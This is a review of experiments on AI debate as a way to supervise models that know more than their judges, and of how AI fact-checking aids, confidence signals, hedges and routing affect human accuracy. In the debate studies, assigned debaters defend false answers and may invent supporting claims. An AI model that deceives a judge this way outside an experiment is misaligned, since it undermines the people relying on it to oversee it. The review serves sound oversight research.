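In a debate, the two sides can also answer each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, an AI trying to win should avoid false statements that its opponent can expose.

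In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debates in which neither side replied to the other. Freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each citing up to three excerpts.

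The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds with the full story. With the story alone, they answered 63–70% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the excerpts raised this to 72–74%, but adding arguments to the excerpts brought no further improvement, with 68–72% correct.

Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. These workers were about as accurate as those who used the arguments. Ten extra words in an argument made people about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

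*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counter-argument to each argument, because a lack of replies might have explained the earlier result. The 16 judges, who had performed best in a pilot study, had up to five minutes per judgement and could decline to answer. With arguments and counter-arguments, they answered 72.2% of questions correctly and 20.7% incorrectly. With only the story and excerpts, they answered 74.8% correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. When the payment scheme encouraged them to decline unless they were at least 75% sure, correct answers fell to 64.7% with arguments and 66.7% without. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

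### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of stories but let only the debaters read them. The debaters could show the judges short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. A judge could end the debate after any round but lost a few points for each extra round.

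Debate was compared with consultancy, in which one adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. However, the researchers introduced consultancy several months after the debates began, and the participants changed over time, so these differences may have affected the comparison.

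When GPT-4 was the debater or consultant, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was poor at answering its opponent. It was also less persuasive than human consultants when arguing for the wrong answer. In those cases, judges were right 87% of the time with GPT-4, compared with 60% with a human.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from GPT-4-Turbo, a later version. For each turn, the system wrote 16 drafts and a second model chose the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds, and software again checked the quotations. The 21 trained human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers. The debates nearly made up for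 not reading the story, since people who read it in full scored at least 89% on questions of this kind.

Judges who could put questions to the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. The judges' confidence did help predict their accuracy. When the researchers kept only judgements made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%.

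The table sets the four experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Access to the story | Rounds | Without debate | With both sides' arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds, plus excerpts | 1 | 72–74% (excerpts) | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes, plus excerpts | 2 | 75% (excerpts) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 2.7 on average | 74% (consultant) | 84% |
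| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | 3 | 60% (question only), 78% (consultant) | 88% |

More rounds probably explain only part of the contrast, since a second round did not help in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues. Replies can still matter, because in a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong in the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could respond.

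The studies differed more in what judges had without the debate. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus excerpts with excerpts alone, and the judges could also search the story themselves. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges without a debate had no information about the story, so the rise from 60% to 88% includes whatever judges learned from the quotations in the debate. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues gave human judges the quotations without the arguments, which would have separated the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments.

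Debate outperformed consultancy because nobody in a consultancy had an incentive to reveal what a dishonest consultant left out. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to draw out the decisive evidence. Quotations cannot explain debate's lead, because consultants could quote too, and the human consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters together.

A person checking an ordinary claim can usually look things up, so the set-up used by Parrish and colleagues is closer to that situation. Hiding the story better models claims whose evidence is too long or too technical for the person to read.

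### Contested claims and prior beliefs

People often already have an opinion about a public controversy, whereas they start with none about an unfamiliar story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims before and after three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers that cited sources. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. Participants could ask questions, and each session took about 11 minutes.

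| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. A single consultant made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. After a consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 39.5% of the initially right answers from people with mainstream views were still right, compared with 60.9% of those from sceptics. But a statistical test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior beliefs was inconclusive.

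Both groups began with similar accuracy because people with broadly correct views can still misjudge specific claims. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes that masks work could easily call this true claim false.

Debate also led to better-calibrated confidence. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50%". They were overconfident in both cases.

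### A larger experiment with a newer model

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The debates covered scientific developments such as nuclear fusion and supercomputers. In one example, a debater argued that the computer Frontier became the first public exascale machine (a billion billion calculations a second) in 2022. The opponent argued that it was the first public petascale machine (a thousand times slower). Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words, and the judge had no source text to check their claims against.

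Each person judged one pair of statements before and after a debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

The groups' different starting points make this result less convincing than it looks. People in the debate group began below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so guessing again would have raised them to about 50% on average. Their final accuracy corresponds to 53 right answers from 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The final 9-point gap between the two groups is only about 1.2 standard errors.

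Other groups in the study did somewhat better. Among people who were about to discuss a debate with others, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read it, although this gain was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The discussion did not improve accuracy further (62.2%). Combining several people's answers by vote, with more weight for confident ones, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

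These modest scores fit the idea that debate helps less when judges cannot check quotations. But the questions, people and debaters also differed from those in earlier experiments, and any of these differences could have affected the scores.

### Why the usual comparison is easy to beat

A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor adviser, because someone who always followed their advice would be right 50% of the time. That person would do no worse after a debate in which neither side influenced them. Most people use an AI that is right considerably more often than this consultant.

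The results of Rahman and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. People were right after about 84% of sessions in which the consultant was right and 37% of those in which the consultant was wrong. If those rates held for a consultant who was right on a share q of claims, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% when

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q) = 0.701

which gives q of about 70%. For the human consultants of Michael and colleagues, the corresponding rates are 60% with a wrong consultant and about 88% with a right one, assuming an even split. There, a consultant would have to be right about 86% of the time to match debate. An adviser that was right on 78% of claims, like ChatGPT in the experiment by Si and colleagues, would therefore beat debate in one experiment and lose in the other.

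These figures are rough because people would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right. They would then accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

Researchers chose the even split deliberately, and Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case for training on human ratings. It shows what happens when people have no reason to expect the adviser to be right, but it doesn't show how debate compares with an ordinary, fairly reliable AI.

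Debate can also be compared with two one-sided cases written separately, which are harder to beat than a single case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports this comparison with an AI judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with a single case, 62.0% with two separate cases and 65.7% with debate. More than half of debate's advantage over a single case therefore came from seeing both sides, and the rest came from the sides answering each other. On easy questions, debate and two separate cases were almost level (82.5% and 82.2%). The judge was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Human judges might respond differently.

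### When truth is easier to defend

The case for debate is that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one because it doesn't conflict with the facts. A false answer usually conflicts with some fact, and an opponent who knows that fact can point it out. In the Torre example, a genuine quotation from a reliable source giving his rank as fifth would end the argument.

Khan and colleagues found evidence of this asymmetry in a tournament between AI debaters with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. The judge therefore became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. When the judge heard from a single consultant instead, its accuracy fell as the consultant became more skilled, because greater skill mainly helped consultants who defended wrong answers.

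But the advantage disappears if the judge cannot tell a real fact from an invented one. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is right. The opponent could object, but the judge would have only the two AIs' conflicting claims to go on. This happened with Torre's ranking, where the false argument was as easy to write as the true one.

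Some falsehoods are hard to refute with quotations. In one question used by Parrish and colleagues, the wrong answer was that an alien ship wanted to deliver its passengers to bounty hunters. The writer arguing for it quoted the ship saying that its masters wanted the passengers unharmed, and claimed that this was typical of bounty hunters. The correct reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can show that something is absent. A judge who cannot read the story has to notice that the writer quoted no mention of bounty hunters, although one would have strengthened the argument.

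Verified quotations also work unusually well for stories, because the text determines what is true. With ordinary claims, each side could support its case with real quotations from documents that disagree.

The judge must also be able to follow the argument. Michael and colleagues point out that some questions may lead to arguments too complex for the judge to understand. In 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debates on coding and logic problems helped AI judges only above a certain level of ability.

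Finally, the honest debater needs to know the truth and present the evidence for it. In 46% of the wrongly judged human debates, the honest debater had not presented important evidence. Khan and colleagues found that weak arguments for the right answer were the most common cause of error with AI debaters. Better debaters could correct this if they are right about the facts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior views, though it used an AI judge and subjective questions. If the same is true of factual claims, a model that shares a common misconception would argue better for the false side.

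## Showing or withholding the AI's verdict and confidence

An AI that argues both sides gives readers twice as much text and no verdict. A simpler way to withhold the verdict is to show only the evidence the AI found. Another option is to show the verdict with a sign of the AI's uncertainty, such as a confidence figure, a colour, or a phrase like "I'm not sure".

### How one AI fact-checker works

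Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared more of these options than anyone else. Their assistant is Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 language model, which they trained further on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps, which they illustrate with a statement about vitamin C in strawberries.

1. It splits the sentence into claims. Here, one is that strawberries contain vitamin C, and the other is that the amount is a large part of what a person needs each day.
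2. It searches the web, getting about five results per query, until it has enough to judge each claim.
3. It selects quotations, copied word for word. One gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, and another gives the content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg.
4. It writes a short explanation for each claim, citing the quotations, and judges the claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which is "accurate" only if every claim is.

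A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it generates its words partly at random. The researchers used this variation to measure confidence. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs that broke the format rules, which left about 33. They took the majority verdict as the AI's verdict and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs end in "accurate" and 13 in "inaccurate", the verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence. Because there are only two possible verdicts, confidence cannot be lower than 50%.

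This method measures how consistently the AI reaches the same verdict across runs. If a false web page comes first in the search results, most runs may use it and agree on the wrong verdict. Even so, the confidence figures were fairly well calibrated on the 1,918 sentences in the study.

The researchers showed participants the output of one run, chosen from those that agreed with the majority. Even people who never saw the AI's verdict therefore saw quotations from a run that had ended in that verdict.

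### Ten versions of the same fact-check

Ten separate groups of about 72 people judged sentences with different parts of this output, or with none of it. Each person judged about 36 sentences and could also research them online. People with an aid read several warnings that it could mislead them.

The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was at most 62%. The researchers focused on these because they planned to accept the AI's verdict on the rest. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%. On the 280 sentences, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people with no aid.

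The table shows people's accuracy on these sentences. Where the paper gives no percentage, the table shows whether accuracy clearly differed from that of people with no aid.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
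| Verdict | No clear difference | Higher | Lower, but could be chance |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear difference | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | No clear difference | Higher | Lower, but could be chance |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (derived) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear difference | 84% | Lower |
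| Debate (two full outputs with opposite verdicts) | 64.9% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Search results with quotations were the only aid that clearly raised overall accuracy, by about 6 points (p = .023). That gain is relative to the 67.3% accuracy of people with no aid, as given in the paper's appendix. One chart's caption gives 69.3% instead, which would make the gain 4 points, but only the appendix figure fits the other results (0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% ≈ 67.4%).

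People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were about 16 points less accurate than people with no aid, which cancelled most of the benefit. The 45% in the table is calculated from the overall figure: (69.8 − 0.605 × 86)/0.395 is about 45.

Search results alone made little difference, although they contained the text the AI quoted. People spent longer on each sentence with any aid than with none, and longest with search results alone. The AI apparently helped most here by picking out a few relevant lines from a long list.

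Debate did not help either. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored it because it was twice as long as the next longest aid. They also had not trained the assistant to argue for a given side, and neither side replied to the other.

### How far the result can be trusted

The gain from quotations could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points. The researchers also compared nine aids with no aid. If none of the aids had any effect, the best of nine independent comparisons would still reach p = .023 or lower about one time in five. The harm from showing the reasoning and verdict together is much better supported (p < .001) and would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

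An attempt to repeat the main result was inconclusive. The researchers reran three of the conditions with new people, who could double their pay by judging at least 80% of their sentences correctly. People shown quotations scored 72.4% and people given no aid scored 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later wave with more practised raters, quotations gave no clear benefit.

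The bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict did much worse than people with no aid. A larger reward reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but the AI's mistakes there were easy to see.

It is also uncertain whether quotations do harm when the AI is wrong. On sentences the AI judged wrongly, people with quotations scored 2.5 points higher than people with no aid, but the data are also consistent with a true loss of 5 points. Some of these people may have had good evidence, because the AI may reach a wrong verdict from sound quotations. Testing how people cope with misleading quotations would require sorting the sentences by whether the quotations point to the right answer.

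The results also come from sentences on which the AI was unusually unreliable. At the rates in the table, adding the reasoning and verdict to the quotations would make people more accurate overall if

0.067q > 0.19(1 − q)

that is, if the AI were right on more than about 74% of sentences. The experiment by Irons and colleagues, which compared three passages with an explanation, gave nearly the same threshold. Jain and colleagues did find that some of the other aids beat quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. On those sentences, though, the AI alone was more accurate than people with any of the aids. Withholding the verdict therefore makes most sense for claims that the AI finds hard, or where catching its errors matters more than average accuracy.

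### Confidence as a number or a label

The same experiment is a weak test of the effect of showing the AI's confidence, because the confidence shown was between 50% and 62% for all 280 sentences. People saw "low" and almost the same percentage each time, which could make them more cautious about the AI's verdicts in general but couldn't help them tell which verdicts to doubt more.

Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when it comes with something else, such as a confidence figure, and perhaps not when it appears alone. The evidence for this distinction is thin. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict with a confidence figure lowered people's accuracy by about 9 percentage points (converted from the reported results), which was just statistically significant (p = .042). The largest drop that was not statistically significant was about 8 points.

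In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) varied confidence much more widely. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. Most answers came with a signal of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, or a change of wording combined with icons for sources.

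Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, averaging 3.77 when the AI's confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Low confidence lowered the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Participants were also poor at judging the answers themselves, rating correct ones only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones.

People trusted the chatbot less when it gave percentages than when it gave labels, even though percentages are more precise. Interviews with eight users suggest that such figures have little effect partly because people disagree about what they mean. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had "double-checked", and that they therefore didn't need to.

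The experiment measured first impressions of a single answer, so participants could not learn from experience whether high confidence was a good sign. It was not, because the researchers attached it to right and wrong answers alike. A calibrated figure that people see many times might work better. An uncalibrated one can also reduce trust in the chatbot. After learning whether the answer was right, people who had seen high confidence lost more trust than those who had seen low confidence.

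In Warren's fact-checking experiment, people used the AI's advice more often when its confidence was high. High AI confidence also made them surer of their own decisions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, they rated their own confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's confidence was high and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

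Readers can't tell from a single confidence figure for a whole answer which part to check. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) instead coloured individual numbers to show confidence. Participants had to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, a question with a definite answer that people can look up.

A first experiment in spring 2023 showed why a warning might be useful. Ninety people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5 to compare cars. The AI tool cut the average time from 3.4 to 1.6 minutes, and on four easy comparisons both groups were right more than 90% of the time. The fifth comparison included the Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down, as the task required. Only 47% of people with the AI tool chose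 the right car, compared with 93% of those with the search engine.

All 51 people with the AI tool chose the car that its answers favoured. Most of those who got the wrong information had pasted in the task's question and asked nothing else, while people who reworded the question often got the right figures. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about the doubtful measurement.

The second experiment used GPT-3, an older model, because its developer let outsiders see the probability the model gave to each piece of text it wrote. The tool coloured a number green if its probability was above 50% and red otherwise. This probability is how likely the model was to write that number at that point, which is different from how likely the number is to be true. The 120 participants saw both colours, only the red, or no colours.

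| Highlighting | Right choice where the AI tended to err |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Colour roughly doubled accuracy because it led people to ask follow-up questions. Nineteen people who saw no colours began the last two tasks by asking for a direct comparison of the cars, and only two of them asked a useful follow-up question in either task. Among people who saw colours and began the same way, useful follow-up questions rose from 5 in the second task, where the AI was reliable, to 15 in the third, where it was not.

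These conditions were close to ideal for highlighting because the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. Errors therefore tended to appear in red, and a second query would usually correct them. Even so, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car. A real model can also be wrong about a number that it was very likely to write. That number would be green, which might make readers less likely to check it than if it had no colour, but the experiment did not test this.

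Highlighting works less well in long answers if it marks too much. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people each checked two long AI answers about subjects such as a person's life or a historical event, and could make only five checks per answer. For one answer, every sentence had a label showing low, medium or high support. For the other, an interface ranked the most doubtful phrases and explained what might be wrong with each, such as the AI confusing two places.

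| | Labels on sentences | Ranked phrases with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Minutes per answer | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checked statements judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in correct judgements could be chance, so the clearest benefit was that people wasted fewer checks. Participants said the labels often marked so many sentences that they couldn't tell where to start. The better interface was more specific, ranked the problems and gave reasons, so the study cannot separate the effects of these features. Six participants worried that the ranked list made them read in fragments or overlook unmarked parts. The figures in the table cover only the statements people chose to check, so they do not show how many errors remained in the rest of the answer.

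### Saying "I'm not sure"

An AI can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in July 2023, and half of these answers were wrong. They could open Copilot's links or search the internet themselves. A separate group saw no AI answers and relied almost entirely on their own searches.

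In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw hedges in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like…". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other, which let them measure the effect of the words alone. The table gives people's accuracy, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

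| | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Overall, people were right 63.9% of the time with an AI that never hedged, and 72.8% with one that hedged in the first person. With impersonal hedges they were right 67.9% of the time, an improvement that could be due to chance. But people with no AI did at least as well as any of these groups (74.2%), and they took less time than people with the unhedged AI. With an AI that was wrong half the time, the hedges mainly undid the harm its answers caused.

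Hedges cost accuracy when the AI is right, so their value depends on where they appear. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 3.0 points on right ones. If h is the share of hedged answers that are right, adding the hedges helps when

0.084(1 − h) > 0.030h

that is, when h is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges the limit is about 57%. These thresholds are rough, because they come from small differences that the researchers explored after their main analysis. Still, they show why an AI that hedges everything, including answers that are nearly always right, would make people less accurate.

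Even if an AI were wrong on 20 of 100 questions and hedged exactly those 20 answers, the hedges would lead to fewer than two extra right answers at the rates above. People in the first-person group also rejected unhedged wrong answers more often than people whose AI never hedged (43.6% against 33.0%). Perhaps seeing some hedges made them more careful with every answer.

First-person hedges may have worked better than impersonal ones because readers blamed the AI for the uncertainty. After the experiment, 21% of people in the first-person group attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where more people thought the question was hard or the sources disagreed. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid such hedges.

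### Verdicts on news headlines

The medical answers always leaned towards yes or no, even when hedged. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested an AI that often gave no verdict. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whether each of 40 American political headlines was likely to be true. The table shows how often it gave each answer.

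| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The study had 2,159 American participants. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline, some could click to reveal it, some saw fact-checks written by people, and some saw only the headlines.

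The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points. Seeing ChatGPT's answers lowered discernment by 4.5 points, which could be chance, while the human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

ChatGPT identified 18 of 20 false headlines but did not help people. Even the human fact-checks hardly changed belief in false headlines. They worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by about 16 points, and ChatGPT had recognised only three of the true ones. An AI's accuracy on false headlines is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is when people's main mistake is doubting true ones.

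ChatGPT's answers did harm in two situations. When it labelled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When its answer about a false headline was uncertain, belief rose by about 9 points. The second result seems to conflict with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where expressions of doubt made people more accurate. The difference is probably that their doubt came with an answer, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems so", and made people less likely to accept it. ChatGPT's "It is possible, but I don't have any information" gives no answer, and may lead someone who had thought a headline absurd to conclude that it could be true. However, ChatGPT gave uncertain answers about only two false headlines, so the rise in belief may be partly due to those particular stories.

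The human fact-checks differed from ChatGPT's answers in accuracy, clarity and content as well as authorship, so comparing them does not show that people prefer human writers. The human versions began by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, and then described the publisher's reputation. The researchers also added the human fact-check group about a year after the others.

Letting people choose whether to see the AI's answer did not help either. Participants who had the choice looked at about half of the answers and showed almost the same discernment as people who saw only headlines. Those who looked at an answer that correctly called a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not look. This is a correlation, and the researchers suggest that people may have looked after making up their minds, to confirm their view or to see whether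 the AI was wrong.

DeVerna told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that the version of ChatGPT in the experiment was "now outdated" and that other models might give different results. That version, GPT-3.5, often had no information about recent events. A later study that DeVerna co-authored, described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, found that giving models curated evidence was the most promising way to improve their verdicts. A model with good evidence could confirm many of the true headlines that GPT-3.5 was unsure about, and those were the headlines where participants had the most to gain. If it called a true story false, though, people might believe it even more readily than they believed GPT-3.5.

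## Deciding which claims go to people, to the AI or to both

In the experiments described so far, a person judged every claim. People assisted by an AI were often less accurate than the AI alone, and their judgments helped most on claims where the AI was unreliable. An organiser can therefore route claims by confidence, asking people only about those on which the AI's confidence is low.

### When routing beats the AI alone

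Let s be the share of claims that go to people, h people's accuracy on those claims and a the AI's accuracy on the same claims. Then

accuracy with routing = accuracy of the AI alone + s(h − a)

Sending some claims to people instead of the AI improves accuracy only if people beat the AI on those claims. People can still be less accurate than the AI overall, as they were in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. The AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was at most 62%, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the majority vote on 71.3%. These sentences made up 14.6% of the total, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

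Low confidence was useful here because it marked sentences on which the AI did much worse than usual and people did only somewhat worse. If the researchers had sent people 280 randomly chosen sentences, overall accuracy would have fallen.

If the AI's confidence is well calibrated, the organiser can use it to estimate how many of the unchecked verdicts are right. Suppose an overconfident AI is right on only 60% of the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence. The organiser would accept those verdicts without a human check, so people would never see the claims where they could help most. Confidence must also be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, which calibration alone does not ensure.

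The gain was small for the work involved. An average of 5.5 people judged each of the 280 sentences, so it took about 1,500 human judgements to get about 30 more correct answers. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

### How much the evidence added

Jain and colleagues then tried sending the 280 sentences to people who saw search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. However, these judgements came from a later wave, which was open to previous participants. The table compares them with the other waves. The figures marked "derived" were calculated from the overall accuracies.

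| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| First wave, no aid | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Later wave, with quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Final wave, no aid | About 78% (derived) | 90.3% |
| Final wave, with quotations | About 80% (derived) | 90.5% |

By the final wave, people with no aid had reached 90.3%, halfway from 89.3% to 91.3%, even though fewer people judged each sentence, which makes a majority vote less reliable. Practice may therefore explain much of the gain that seemed to come from the quotations.

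Comparisons within a wave are fairer. In the final wave, quotations added only 0.2 points to overall accuracy. In the earlier comparison of ten versions of the fact-check, quotations raised individual accuracy on these sentences by 6 points, which would add about 0.9 points over the whole set. Quotations probably helped people who were fairly new to the task but helped little once they had more practice.

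### Tasks where routing gained little

Two later projects, both led by Rishub Jain, tested routing on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined people's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents, difficult science and deception. Routing gave the right answer to 69.3% of the questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

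Neither condition for success held. The AI's confidence was similar whether its answer was right or wrong. On the questions where its confidence was lowest, people with no aid were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. Some questions came from tests for specialists, so ordinary people had little chance of correcting the AI. When people also saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, they were right 38.3% of the time, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions.

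Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, calculated how much accuracy could improve with a perfect router, which would send each question to people or to the AI, depending on which would answer it correctly. Their 3,957 questions included factual questions and judgements about whether an AI agent's actions were safe. A Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of them, and the most common answer among three people was right on 62.5%. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect router would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

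Real routers fell far short of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Improving the calibration of the AI's confidence did not necessarily make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

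Aids can also make routing less effective. When people saw three possible answers from the AI, their accuracy on questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their mistakes had become more like the AI's, so sending them a claim was less likely to correct an AI error.

Most of these results come from combining answers that people and the AI gave separately. In practice, people may know they were given a claim because the AI was unsure, and this may change how they judge it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined this with clinicians. Withholding some of the AI's predictions reduced the overall harm from following wrong ones, but clinicians more often missed conditions that were present (false negatives).

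No confidence threshold catches an error that the AI makes with high confidence. Cohen and colleagues make this point about their own simulated routing of visual puzzles, although the routing scored higher than people did with any form of help.

### Choosing between a person and the AI with V(x)

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) worked out which claims to automate and what to show people about the rest. Their method starts from x, the AI's probability that a claim is true. If x = 0.2, the AI would call the claim false with 80% confidence.

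If x is calibrated and the organiser labels the claim automatically, a label of "true" is right with probability x and a label of "false" is right with probability 1 − x. The better label is therefore right with probability max(x, 1 − x).

The organiser can instead show x to a person, who looks into the claim and decides. V(x) is the probability that this person is right. The best choice for each claim is then:
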